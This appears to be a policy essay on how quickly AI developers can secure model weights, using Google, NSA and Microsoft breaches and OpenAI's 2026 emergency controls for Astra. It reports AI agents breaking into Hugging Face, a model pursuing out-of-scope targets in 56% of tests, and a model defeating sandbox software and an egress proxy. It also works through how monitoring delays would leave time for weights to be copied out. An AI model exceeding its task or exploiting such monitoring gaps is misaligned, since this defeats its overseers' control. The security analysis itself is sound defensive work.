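A simple calculation supports him. Suppose each person independently has a one in a thousand chance of sharing access with an outsider.

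| People with access | Chance that at least one shares it |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5% |
| 500 | 39% |
| 2,000 | 86% |

The one-in-a-thousand figure is invented, and better screening would lower it. But a developer that halved the risk per person and then admitted twice as many people would face about the same overall risk. The same calculation applies to LLaMA, except that each LLaMA recipient could give away the model permanently, while a Project Glasswing user could share only access that Anthropic could later withdraw.

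A restricted release therefore protects the weights much better if the developer keeps them and gives outsiders remote access to the model. Even then, the release gives a state a list of companies to target. Contractors can be a weaker point than the well-known partners, because few people know who they are or how well they protect their accounts.

### Suspicions about China

Neither case has a confirmed state attacker, but there are suspicions about Mythos. Lindner told Fortune that if an online group could get in, China must have done so already. He cited no evidence of a Chinese operation.

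In June, *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cited one unnamed person who said the US order was partly a response to suspicions that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. It was unclear which group this was, how it had got in, or how the White House knew. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, instead said the government issued the order because it had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards and Anthropic had refused to fix it. Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access in their talks about the order.

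US officials had also become concerned about a South Korean telecommunications company that Anthropic had given access, according to an article published by the office of US Representative Liccardo. The forecasting service FutureSearch identifies the company as SK Telecom and says it got access in early June, about a week before the order. FutureSearch estimates a roughly 20% chance that any China-linked entity had meaningful access. It also notes that SK Telecom denies improper ties and that no public evidence shows the company passed access on.

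That figure is a forecaster's judgement and adds no evidence. Even if the suspicion is correct, it is about use of the model, and none of these accounts mentions stolen weights. The public record therefore does not show how long a state attacker would take to steal weights.

### Publicity and the case for keeping quiet

Outsiders can learn from an announcement which model is worth the effort of stealing. Tim Mackey of the security company Black Duck Software compared Anthropic's message about Mythos to a challenge in a hacking contest, where people compete to prove that they got in. By this reasoning, a developer that discovers a capability jump should strengthen its security before announcing it. In the earlier example, delaying the announcement by two weeks was enough to prevent the outside attacker's theft.

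Keeping quiet about a model protects it only from people who would otherwise learn about it from the announcement. The Mythos group was looking for unreleased models before Anthropic announced this one. If the claim that it had access to other unreleased models is true, it reached some that Anthropic had said nothing about.

A capability jump is also hard to keep secret. Fortune learned of Mythos because Anthropic had left details of it in a publicly accessible database, so outsiders could take an interest before the company was ready. In its April risk report, Anthropic describes heavy internal use of Mythos Preview for coding and other work. Employees who use a much better model every day can tell that it is better, and any of them might mention it to a friend at another company.

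Silence about a new model mainly harms the people who could have prepared for it. Mozilla could not have fixed its 271 vulnerabilities with a model it did not know about. In May, 35 members of the US House of Representatives cited Mythos when they asked for a national plan to deal with AI-assisted hacking, according to MLex's *US House lawmakers urge 'federal-industry' response to AI-charged cyber threats* (2026). They also wanted more defenders to have controlled access to such models. If rival developers were about to reach the same ability, each month of silence would have left defenders one month less to repair their systems.

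Outside testing need not suffer as much, because a developer can give a model to a government institute without announcing it. Such testing can be valuable. When the UK AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5 with its safeguards removed and with internet access, the model took unauthorised actions online. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* identifies this test as the immediate cause of many changes to the company's risk assessment, including to its appendix on weight security. But independent researchers cannot check a model they have never heard of, so the public has to trust the developer and the testers it chose. Each outside tester also adds people and systems that an attacker could use to get in.

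A developer can also reveal that a model exists without letting anyone outside use it. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Zvi, 2026) discusses an unreleased model that Anthropic disclosed in August and called only "Model 2". It scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview. Zvi suggests several possible reasons for holding it back, including that it is too specialised or too dangerous. Such disclosure warns the public and avoids the risk from partners' accounts, but defenders can't use the model, and thieves still learn that Anthropic has a better model than the ones it sells.

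Silence makes the most sense when the security upgrade is short. A developer that needs two weeks to fix a known weakness could delay its announcement that long with little harm to the public, especially if it privately warned a few governments and software makers. If the upgrade takes a year, hundreds of employees would have to keep the secret while other companies catch up and defenders lose a year of preparation. A patient attacker might still copy the weights during that time.

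## How long Google, the NSA and Microsoft took to harden after breaches

The longest records of security upgrade times come from organisations that tightened their security after a serious breach. Google, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and Microsoft all had large budgets, skilled staff and an obvious reason to hurry. Each made some important changes within weeks or months, but others took years.

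| Organisation | Breach | Hardening began | Unfinished work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Theft of intellectual property, disclosed in January 2010 | 2010 | In December 2014, Google was still moving applications to its new access system |
| NSA | Edward Snowden's disclosures, June 2013 | June 2013 | In September 2022, data centres still lacked proper two-person access |
| Microsoft | Theft of US officials' email, mid-2023 | November 2023 | In July 2026, three objectives had reached their target |

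### Google's new access system

In December 2009 Google detected intruders operating from China. In January 2010 it disclosed that they had stolen some of its intellectual property, and the same day it began switching Gmail users to encrypted connections by default. It could do this quickly because Gmail already offered encryption as an option.

Changing how employees reached Google's internal systems took far longer. Like most companies, Google trusted a computer more if it was on the company's own network, so an intruder who took over one employee's machine gained some of that trust. In 2010, Google began a "massive project" to replace this arrangement, according to *How to use BeyondCorp to ditch your VPN* (Saltonstall, 2017). The new system, BeyondCorp, checks the user and the device whichever network they connect from.

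*BeyondCorp* (2016) describes the main parts of the system. An inventory service constantly collects information about every known device, and another service determines how far to trust each one. A central engine then allows or refuses each request, and gateways in front of the company's systems enforce the decision. The system depends on a reliable list of devices, which Google had to build. According to eWeek's *Google Outlines Best Practices for Zero-Trust Data Access Controls*, Google tracked its equipment with many separate tools before 2010, and combining them took time and considerable investment.

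Google also had to avoid disrupting its own business. Some older applications needed direct access to the server network and would have failed on computers moved to the new, less trusted network. Engineers used traffic logs to find these applications, fixed them, and moved each computer only after confirming that it would work on the new network.

Google published its first BeyondCorp paper in December 2014, while it was still moving applications to the new system. *How Google adopted BeyondCorp* (Tishbi, Goel and McWilliams, June 2019) looks back on the lessons. On a page archived in October 2021, Google said that "most Googlers" used BeyondCorp every day, though "most" may be loose wording rather than a sign that some staff still used the old system.

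The project therefore took more than four years, though Google has not published a completion date. Some of that time went toward letting employees work from anywhere without a VPN (a private connection into the company network), a goal that had little to do with the breach. A company that only wanted to keep intruders out could have built something less convenient sooner.

### The NSA after Snowden

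In June 2013, newspapers began publishing secret documents that Snowden, an NSA contractor in Hawaii, had copied. The Department of Defense Inspector General estimated that he copied about 1.5 million documents between August 2012 and May 2013.

The NSA began a programme of 40 security measures the same month, and its director asked for all of them to be finished by June 2015. That June, the agency told Congress it had completed 34. Auditors then examined seven of the 40, chosen because those measures dealt with the greatest risks, and issued a secret report in August 2016.

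| Measure | NSA reported it complete | Auditors' finding in 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Count system administrators and remove rights they did not need | August 2013 | Effective |
| Define levels of administrator access | December 2014 | Effective |
| Require two people for access to data centres | – | Partial: unlocked server racks at three of the four sites visited |
| Require two-stage login for administrators | – | Partial: some high-risk users left out |
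| Monitor privileged users with software | – | Not effective: did not cover everyone |
| Reduce the number of privileged users | July 2013 | Not effective: the number rose |
| Reduce the number of people allowed to move data on removable media | March 2014 | Not effective: the number rose |

Privileged users have accounts with more control over computer systems than ordinary work requires. The NSA did not know how many it had at the time of the leak. It had kept the list by hand in a spreadsheet, which it could no longer produce for the auditors. Between July and September 2013, it withdrew privileged access from some users and made them reapply. That was a fast and sensible emergency step, but the number of privileged users then rose steadily as the agency approved new requests.

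The file listing the people who could move data on removable media had become corrupted in the months before the leak. A developer with the same problem would not know which employees could carry model weights out of the building.

The auditors blamed poor planning. Government Executive (2017), reporting on a redacted version of the audit, said the NSA had lacked a strategy and a detailed plan for the whole programme. A senior official told the auditors that the agency had cared more about acting than about assessing specific risks. The NSA replied that it had needed to act urgently after the leak, and that it had made extensive progress quickly while continuing its missions. The agency could not have waited for a perfect plan in the summer of 2013, but it reported some measures as complete when they were not.

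The two-person rule took longest. The NSA's director introduced it after the Snowden leak so that nobody could reach sensitive information without a colleague's approval, according to Nextgov's *NSA Hasn’t Implemented Post-Snowden Security Fixes, Audit Finds* (2018). In 2018, the agency's inspector general found that the NSA was not applying the rule properly in data centres and equipment rooms. The NSA agreed with all of the inspector general's recommendations (NSA, 2018), so the delay did not come from disagreement over the need for the rule.

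The same finding appears, in almost the same words, in the NSA Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2020) and its *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2022), which covers the six months to September 2022, more than nine years after the leak. The public reports don't give the number of sites at fault. Most sites may have followed the rule by then, but inspectors still regarded the problem as significant.

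The reports also show that the agency acted on many recommendations quickly, though others stayed open for years. In that half-year of 2022, the inspector general made 327 recommendations, and the agency closed 137 of them (42%) within the period. In the half-year to March 2020, it closed 39 of 94 (41%). But in September 2022, 332 of the 561 open recommendations were more than a year old, and 30 were more than five years old. The recommendations cover everything from emergency planning to accounting, as well as computer security, so these figures describe how the agency carries out changes in general.

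After Snowden, the NSA learned that another contractor, Harold Martin, had been taking secret material home for about two decades. FBI agents arrested him in August 2016, two days before the date on the audit, and seized roughly 50 terabytes of data, though not all of it was necessarily classified. The weights of a leading AI model would take up a small part of that space.

### Microsoft's Secure Future Initiative

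In mid-2023, hackers linked to China read the email of senior US officials, including the commerce secretary. They had stolen a Microsoft signing key, which let them forge the digital passes that show a user has logged in. In an April 2024 report, the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel that investigated major incidents, called the intrusion preventable and Microsoft's security culture inadequate. When the report came out, Microsoft still did not know how the hackers had obtained the key.

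According to the board, Microsoft created the key in 2016 and should have retired it years before the breach. It replaced such keys by hand until 2021, when it stopped after the process led to a major outage. It had not finished building a system to replace them automatically, so the old key still worked in 2023, which made the breach possible.

Microsoft took about two weeks to replace the stolen key after the US State Department reported the intrusion. Preventing similar attacks was a much larger job. In November 2023 Microsoft announced the Secure Future Initiative, a programme to improve security across the company. Later that month, Russian state hackers got in through an old test account that had no second login step and that the programme had not yet secured. They went on to read the email of some Microsoft executives, and Microsoft detected them in January 2024.

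Microsoft expanded the programme in May 2024. It later estimated that the work so far was equivalent to 34,000 engineers working full time for 11 months on 28 objectives (THE Journal, *Microsoft Announces Host of Security Advancements*, 2025). Senior leaders reviewed progress every two weeks, and the board reviewed it every quarter (Campus Technology, *Microsoft Announces Security Advancements*, 2025). Few organisations could put that much effort into security, so a shortage of staff or management attention is unlikely to explain the slow parts of the programme.

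The clearest series of figures concerns logins that resist phishing, in which an attacker tricks someone into giving away a password.

| Microsoft's report | Share with phishing-resistant login |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | 92% of employees' productivity accounts |
| November 2025 | 99.6% of employees and devices |
| July 2026 | 99.97% of pairs of users and devices |

Practical 365's *Practical Protection*, an independent commentary, called the 92% figure good progress. The later figures come from Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) and *Securing our future* (2026). Microsoft counted something slightly different each time, so the figures show its speed only roughly. They suggest that the company took about 17 months to cover nine tenths of its accounts and another seven months to cover nearly all the rest. An attacker may need only one unprotected pair, and 99.97% coverage still leaves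 30 in every 100,000.

Other work was further from completion in July 2026, 32 months after Microsoft started. The company had stopped 83% of its pipelines, the automated systems that assemble its software, from fetching components from unapproved sources. It had removed 730,000 unused apps by September 2024 and 1.4 million in total by July 2026, so it was still finding large numbers of them after the first clear-out.

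Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) states that three objectives had reached their target, three were nearly complete and twelve had made significant progress. If the programme still had 28 objectives, the other ten had made less progress. Attackers can use any weakness that exists today, even if Microsoft is reasonable to say that "security is continuous, not a destination".

All these figures come from Microsoft, and no outside auditor has published a check of them like the Inspector General's at the NSA. The US government dismissed the Cyber Safety Review Board's members in January 2025. Thurrott's *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report* also rejects the company's claim that this is the largest security engineering effort in history, because Microsoft did not halt development of its main products as it had during a 2002 security campaign. Microsoft kept releasing products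 while it hardened them, so it could have done the work in less than 32 months.

### The 30-day sprint of 2015

The US government made one large security improvement in about a month. In June 2015 its personnel agency, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), disclosed that hackers had stolen employees' records. The hackers had also taken information from background checks on 21.5 million people. On 12 June the White House gave federal agencies 30 days to fix their most urgent weaknesses. It told them to repair serious flaws, limit the number of privileged users and make staff log in with something stronger than a password.

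The use of strong login rose quickly at civilian agencies, according to the results the White House published at the end of July.

| Users | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All users | 42% | 72% |
| Privileged users | 33% | Nearly 75% |

The "before" figures came from the agencies' previous quarterly reports, so some of the rise may have happened before the sprint began. Agencies could move fast mainly because they already had the equipment. A 2004 presidential directive, issued almost 11 years before the sprint, had ordered a standard identity card for federal employees. Most employees already carried one with a chip that could log them in to a computer, but many agencies had never made them use it.

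It did not replace old computer systems. OPM's leaders told Congress that some systems were too old for the encryption critics wanted. In November 2018 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that OPM had left undone more than a third of the 80 security recommendations the office had made since the breach.

The sprint also came too late to protect the stolen files, because the hackers had copied the background checks in the summer of 2014, almost a year before the White House ordered the sprint.

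### Why the slow parts are slow

Organisations often start hardening without a full list of their users, accounts and devices. The NSA had no reliable count of its privileged users, Google had no single list of devices, and Microsoft did not finish its inventory of network devices until 2025. An organisation cannot be sure that every account has a secure login until it has found every account. This work tends to get harder towards the end, because the last accounts are often forgotten ones, like the test account the Russian hackers used.

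Old systems make hardening take longer because they may not support the new protection. The owner must then rewrite, replace or isolate them, often after everyone who built them has left. Switching them off can be difficult too. In 2020 the NSA's inspector general found that the agency had no comprehensive policy for retiring its information systems.

Testing is slow because a security change can stop people from working. Google could have moved every computer to the new network at once and repaired the applications that failed, but thousands of employees might have lost tools they needed. A security change caused an outage at Microsoft in 2021. Its engineers then became too cautious, and a key they were reluctant to replace later gave hackers access to officials' email.

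An administrator can require stronger logins with a central setting, but some measures depend on people doing something inconvenient every day. A two-person rule takes up a second employee's time whenever someone needs access, including at night and at small sites. Staff may leave a server rack unlocked to save a few minutes. Permissions also tend to accumulate, because refusing a request delays someone's work today, while granting it rarely causes visible harm.

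Purchasing rules can also delay simple fixes. In 2011 the NSA's inspector general found that staff and contractors could buy computer equipment without the required approval. The agency had an automatic check for software purchases by 2020, but in September 2022 it was still developing one for hardware. New contract terms for hardware suppliers had to wait until that check existed. Buildings and specialised chips cause longer delays.

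### What can be done in weeks

The fast and slow steps differ less in importance than in how much an organisation has to discover or rebuild before it can act.

| Step | Time taken |
|---|---|
| Google begins to make encryption the default in Gmail | Same day as the announcement |
| Microsoft replaces the stolen key | About 2 weeks |
| Federal agencies raise the use of strong login from 42% to 72% | About a month |
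| NSA withdraws some privileged rights and makes users reapply | 1 to 3 months |
| Microsoft gives about nine tenths of staff accounts phishing-resistant login | About 17 months |
| Google moves its staff and applications to BeyondCorp | More than 4 years |
| NSA applies two-person access properly at its data centres | Unfinished after 9 years |

The four fastest steps used existing tools, and a central team could carry them out or order them. They also left most of the system unchanged. Replacing a stolen key, for example, stops the thief from using the old one but doesn't fix the weakness that let the thief obtain it. These steps can reduce the danger in the first weeks after a capability jump, provided the developer follows them with the slower work.

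The speed of the first step is also a poor guide to how long the whole upgrade will take, because people naturally do the easiest work first. After the summer of 2013, the NSA could report that it had counted its administrators and withdrawn privileged rights, and its director expected the rest to follow within a year or two. An AI developer that bases its schedule on the first few months would make the same mistake.

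### Whether an AI developer would be faster

An AI developer should be able to harden faster than these organizations did. OpenAI was founded in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021, so they have few systems as old as OPM's. They also have thousands of employees, compared with more than 200,000 at Microsoft. And they can secure the weights first and leave most other data for later, whereas Microsoft had to protect email, customer accounts and software that much of the world relies on. If the weights are on a small part of the network, a developer might secure that part in months, even if the rest of the company takes years.

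A narrow plan still has a weakness, because people who work with the weights also use email, laptops and ordinary office accounts, and an attacker can start with any of them. The Russian hackers who read Microsoft executives' messages began with a test account unrelated to those executives. The protected area needs a boundary that holds even if an attacker controls an employee's laptop, which is close to what Google built with BeyondCorp.

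Constant change makes the task harder. During training, developers regularly save copies of the unfinished weights, called checkpoints, and researchers make further copies to test or modify, so a list of copies could be out of date within days. New computer clusters and new models also arrive during the upgrade. But engineers who rebuild their systems every few months have many chances to improve security, and they don't have to preserve a 20-year-old application.

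Researchers' access is probably the largest obstacle. Dean's 2025 estimate assumed that about 1,000 employees at a leading company could work with the weights. A developer could withdraw all of that access in an afternoon and make people reapply, as the NSA did with some of its users. Researchers would then ask for it back, many with good reasons, and the number with access could rise again within a year. To keep it low, the developer must give researchers another way to do their experiments, such as software that runs tests on the weights without letting anyone copy them, and this takes time to build and test.

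Several AI developers run their models in data centres that belong to Microsoft, Google or Amazon, so they may have to wait for security changes that only the owner can make. But they can also benefit from work the owner has already done. A company that starts improving its security today can buy products based on ideas that Google had to develop for itself after 2010, and AI tools that find and repair flaws may shorten the work further.

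The motives of these organizations are harder to compare with an AI developer's. Google, the NSA and Microsoft acted after public embarrassment, when their problems were undeniable. After a capability jump, a developer may have only a worrying test result and no sign of an intruder, while its rivals continue to release models. Its managers might therefore take longer to decide on an upgrade and be less willing to accept disruption. But a developer can stop using the system it wants to protect, which the NSA could not do. In June 2026, Anthropic switched off two models for all customers within about a day. Taking a model out of use makes it easier for engineers to make changes that would otherwise interrupt customers, but it protects the weights only if the developer also disconnects or deletes the copies.

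A well-prepared AI developer could therefore plausibly change logins, permissions and keys within weeks, and enclose its weights within several months to a year. Nobody has tested that estimate against a state attacker, and it excludes upgrades that require new buildings or chips. A developer that still has to find all the copies of its weights and redesign its researchers' tools might well take two or three years.

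## OpenAI's emergency controls for Astra in August 2026

In August 2026, OpenAI's tests suggested that Astra, a model it was still developing, might be able to break into well-protected computer systems without human help. The next day, OpenAI announced stricter security controls and stopped any work on Astra that did not meet them. It began releasing the model four weeks later.

### Two warnings in a few weeks

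By then OpenAI was already hardening its research systems because of a different model. In July it was testing how well AI agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools, could attack flawed programs. The agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) attributes the break-in to another unreleased OpenAI model, and OpenAI says Astra had no part in it.

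According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped running its most advanced models on research computers in any job that could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores.

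The second warning came from tests of Astra over a few days in early August. OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework, has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches Critical for hacking if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical, and it published the finding the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

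| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| July | Agents break into Hugging Face, and OpenAI pauses many research jobs |
| 6 August | OpenAI concludes that it cannot rule out Critical for Astra |
| 7 August | OpenAI announces tighter controls and pauses Astra work that does not meet them |
| 18 August | Many Astra jobs and the largest planned training run are still on hold |
| 28 August | The large training run restarts |
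| 1 September | OpenAI rates Astra Critical, with some smaller training runs still on hold |
| 3 September | Release begins |

OpenAI acted almost four weeks before it was sure. Two later posts, *Path to Astra* (2026) and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), give the evidence behind the final rating. Astra built a working attack on a widely used web browser in 29 hours. Experts then found that the test version lacked some of the usual protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to make the attack work on the official release. It also gained full control of a well-protected operating system within 12 hours.

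Outside evidence was more mixed. Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges, compared with 34 for OpenAI's previous best model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, so an evaluator with a stricter standard for Critical might have rated Astra below it. A lower rating would hardly have made Astra less attractive to thieves, because a model that finds unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases is valuable to any intelligence service.

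In its posts, OpenAI reported when tests found these abilities in Astra, but not when Astra gained them during training. The exposure window therefore opened before 6 August, and nobody outside the company can say how long before.

OpenAI announced the jump one day after discovering it, naming the model and describing what it might be able to do. The developer in the earlier invented example waited 16 days. Any thief drawn by OpenAI's announcement could start work on the day the upgrade began.

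### What the Preparedness Framework required

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model that reaches the High threshold needs security controls that meet a High standard, and it needs safeguards against misuse before its release. A model that reaches the Critical threshold also needs safeguards during development, and OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

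That wording implies that no Critical standard existed in April 2025, when OpenAI published this version. The company then had about 16 months to write one before needing it. On 18 August 2026, it reported that it had defined stronger requirements in the weeks since the Hugging Face incident and had started implementing them. Writing the requirements earlier would have taken only staff time, and would have let engineers begin moving their jobs to the new systems as soon as the test results came in.

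The rule also ends the halt once OpenAI has specified the controls, even if they don't work yet. On its own, this would let the company write down a demanding standard, restart development immediately and build the protections later. Another passage guards against this by requiring safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risks during development.

Whether OpenAI followed the rule depends on how one reads it. The company paused the Astra jobs that failed the new requirements, let others continue, and ran training on a smaller scale, so development never fully stopped. On a strict reading, it should have halted everything on 7 August, because OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how it meets AI laws, says the company has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule out that they were. On a looser reading, the controls announced that day were the new standard,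 and any job that met them could continue.

The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had already argued that the document is a weak commitment because its sections on safeguards don't specify how certain OpenAI must be that the safeguards work. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* suggests that the bigger test will be whether the next version makes the emergency safeguards permanent.

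### How a pause replaces missing security

A developer can pause work until it can do it safely. A pause requires no new buildings, chips or software, and it starts as soon as managers order it. The developer accepts a delay instead of the risk of working without the missing protection. Anthropic had earlier written interim measures into its own policy for the same purpose.

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI reviewed each paused job to decide whether it could safely resume. Some restarted under the new controls, and others needed changes first. This gave research teams a reason to finish their security work, because their experiments could resume only after passing the review. The NSA's upgrade lacked this pressure, because people could keep working while security measures were unfinished.

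The same arrangement gives a team waiting to restart its experiment a reason to press for a lenient check. It works best if the person who approves the restart has no stake in the experiment. OpenAI did not say in its posts who that person was.

A pause also depends on the developer's willingness to accept it while rivals carry on. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that this may have been the first time a leading AI company committed to slowing one of its models because of hacking concerns. In February, Anthropic had withdrawn a pledge to pause training if a model's abilities outgrew the company's control. OpenAI's decision shows that a company will accept a delay of several weeks, but some protections take years to build, and pausing that long would be a far larger sacrifice.

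### Which controls worked at once

OpenAI's controls range from orders it could give immediately to systems it had to build.

| Control | Timing reported by OpenAI | Use against a thief |
|---|---|---|
| Stop jobs that can run code or reach the internet | Immediate | Closes some routes in and out |
| Offer a restricted way to run code | "Fairly quickly" | Small |
| Monitor Astra's actions | In place by 7 August | Small, unless the thief works through the model |
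| Remove risky shared services and reduce permanent access rights | Reported by 18 August | Leaves fewer accounts worth hijacking |
| Isolate jobs from the internet and from each other | Partly in place by 18 August | Makes it harder to send weights out |
| Move jobs into stronger sandboxes | Unfinished on 18 August | Blocks attacks that start in code the model runs |
| Encrypt checkpoints and tighten access to them | Announced 7 August, reported in use 3 September | Protects stored weights directly |

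The quickest steps switched something off or extended a tool that OpenAI already had. For example, OpenAI had long monitored its internal coding agents and its most advanced reinforcement learning, but not every job in which a model used tools, so it could extend that monitoring to Astra instead of inventing a new system. Federal agencies could likewise build on their existing identity cards in 2015.

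Isolation took longer because it changed how the research systems fit together. OpenAI now requires stronger sandboxes (sealed environments where code can run without touching anything else) for any job that runs code written by a model, and for software that an attack hidden in a model's output could take over. It also redesigned its networks so that an intruder would have to defeat at least two protections to reach the internet or another internal network. RAND's higher security levels also require several independent layers of protection, but around the weights, while OpenAI describes layers around each job.

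Researchers had built their experiments for the old, more open systems, so engineers had to move and adapt them. OpenAI moved safety and alignment research first. Eleven days after the announcement, "a significant number" of Astra jobs were still waiting. On 1 September, 25 days after the announcement, OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experiments.

The work also took longer than these 25 days, because the hardening began in July. A developer first warned by a surprising test result would have to start from nothing that day. OpenAI's experience is consistent with the earlier estimate that a well-prepared company can make important changes within weeks but needs longer to enclose its weights completely.

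### Encryption and the 30-minute alert

OpenAI explains its protection of the weights less than its other emergency controls. In its 7 August post, it promised "enhanced model weight protections and encryption", and the system card reports encryption and stricter access controls for Astra's checkpoints. The 18 August post, which gives the most detail about the engineering, doesn't mention the weights.

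It is also unclear how much of this was new. The *Frontier Governance Framework* from May says that OpenAI already encrypted unreleased weights in storage and during transfer, logged access to them and required more than one person to approve it. The company may have extended these rules to unfinished checkpoints or replaced them with stronger ones.

Encryption protects weights on a stolen disk or in an intercepted transfer. But a computer has to decrypt the weights to run the model, so an intruder who controls that computer or has the key can still copy them. Confidential computing is meant to address this weakness, but OpenAI's August and September posts do not mention it.

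The monitoring system is much better documented. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass suspicious cases to slower, more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If the model seems to have crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages staff, who should pause the job unless they can show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

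In the worst case, about an hour could pass before anyone stops the job. A 10-gigabit-per-second line can move 4.5 terabytes in that time, more than enough for the one- and two-terabyte models in the earlier examples. The monitoring could interrupt a long hacking attempt, but it could not be relied on to stop a model that is already being copied out at full speed. Only network limits could do that, and OpenAI has not published a figure for how much data can leave.

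The monitors also track the model's actions, so they would not detect a person who logs in with a stolen password and copies a file. The system card mentions separate tools that detect attempts to steal the weights, but does not describe how quickly they work.

### What the controls cost

OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models. If 10,000 chips were running models under these rules, the monitors would need about 2,000 more. The share varies a great deal between jobs, and the extra chips are needed for as long as the monitoring continues. OpenAI added a similar system for customers who use Astra with tools, at what it calls a "significant compute cost".

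The pause had a different downside, lost research time, which grew each day until work resumed. OpenAI lost two weeks of reinforcement learning on its next products and a longer period on its largest run. It describes "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no dollar figure. Fortune (2026) reports that the pauses after the Hugging Face incident delayed Astra's release by some weeks.

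The controls also hindered defenders. At first, OpenAI let only a small group of testers, including the US government and companies that protect critical systems, use Astra's strongest hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged these limits would prevent some legitimate security work. OpenAI also warned customers that the new monitors might stop harmless tasks, including some unrelated to hacking.

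These burdens help explain why a developer might put off such controls until a test result or an incident forces it to act. A 20% computing overhead is easier to justify for one model with alarming results than for every model that might turn out to have them. OpenAI's rules reflect this by requiring monitoring of all use with tools for Astra, but only of training and tests with tools for other models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

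### Whether the pause shortened the exposure window

Astra's checkpoints were still in storage while the experiments were paused in August. Until the new protections worked, an employee or intruder who could reach that storage could have copied them.

The pause may still have made theft harder during the window. Each running job copies the weights onto more machines, which need network connections and accounts that can reach them. With fewer jobs running, an attacker has fewer machines and accounts to target. A pause can also shorten the window, because engineers can change a system faster when nobody is using it. OpenAI has not published how many jobs it stopped or how much time it saved, so neither benefit can be measured.

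Both benefits were partial because Astra stayed in use. Training and tests that met the new rules continued. OpenAI also arranged for government agencies and selected safety organisations to test the model, and recommended security controls to its outside testing partners. As with Mythos Preview, each outside tester gives attackers another possible way in. Astra had to pass an alignment check and go through a period of restricted use before more OpenAI staff could use it as a coding assistant.

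A pause could not have helped against an intruder who had copied the weights before 6 August, and it would have done little against an employee whose job included managing the stored checkpoints.

A pause protects a model best when it comes before the model is trained. The large training run that OpenAI held back until 28 August was for future versions of Astra. Their weights did not exist yet and could not be stolen, so OpenAI could put the new requirements in place before it had anything more valuable to protect. Astra's own weights already existed when OpenAI introduced the requirements. A developer that must choose what to pause first therefore has a good reason to start with training the next model, even if the current one seems more urgent.

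Releasing Astra raised the risk of weight theft again, because a widely used model has to run on many machines and needs a looser limit on outgoing data. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that on 3 September OpenAI opened the model to a limited set of organisations and promised it to paying ChatGPT customers and software developers within days. OpenAI had therefore judged its customer systems ready while some research experiments were still waiting. That judgement is plausible, since OpenAI says its production safeguards would have prevented the Hugging Face incident, but those safeguards control what the model does, not who can copy it.

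### Containing a model and stopping a thief

*Path to Astra* names misuse by people and unauthorised harmful actions by the model as the two dangers OpenAI had to guard against. It does not list theft of the weights, although theft would defeat most of the protection against misuse.

According to the system card, the ordinary version of Astra completes 2.4% of requests to write a demonstration attack on a known kind of flaw, while Daybreak Blue, the version for approved defenders, completes 92%. OpenAI can maintain that difference only while people use Astra on its servers.

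Some measures both contain the model and help prevent theft by people. A network that keeps an agent from reaching the internet also makes it harder for a person to send files out through the same machine. Reducing permanent access rights limits what either a person or a model can do with a stolen account. If a misaligned model tried to copy its own weights, the containment system would be the protection against theft. OpenAI had reason to take that danger seriously after July. It later recreated the hardest tasks from the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in and added tempting targets outside the assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went after those targets in 56% of the tests, while Astra did so in none.

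Even if Astra behaves well in tests, a person could use its abilities against OpenAI. In one experiment, OpenAI asked Astra to break software similar to what the company uses in its own sandboxes. Astra defeated 10 of 22 targets, while GPT-5.6 Sol defeated one. The ten included one of three egress proxies, which are programs that control which data may leave a network. OpenAI says it doesn't rely on these programs alone for security, because other layers surround them.

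This result matters for the timing of an upgrade. A jump in hacking ability makes the weights more valuable and weakens the software that protects them, since anyone with such a model can search that software for flaws. The developer then needs better security just to keep the same level of protection. The result also supports RAND's demand that SL4 systems enforce limits on outgoing data in hardware.

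### What outsiders can check

OpenAI's August and September posts do not give the company's security level on RAND's scale or name the kind of attacker the controls should stop. They use words such as "stricter" and "enhanced", but OpenAI has described its earlier security only in general terms. The measures are consistent with a company at SL3 adding parts of SL4, or with one still completing SL3. They do not show whether a state could have stolen Astra in August or in September.

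OpenAI says its internal report on the safeguards contains information that could help attackers, which is a good reason to withhold some details. But OpenAI also had a product to release, and it wrote the requirements, judged whether its systems met them and published the result itself. The news reports confirm that the White House knew of the delay, but otherwise rely mostly on OpenAI's announcements.

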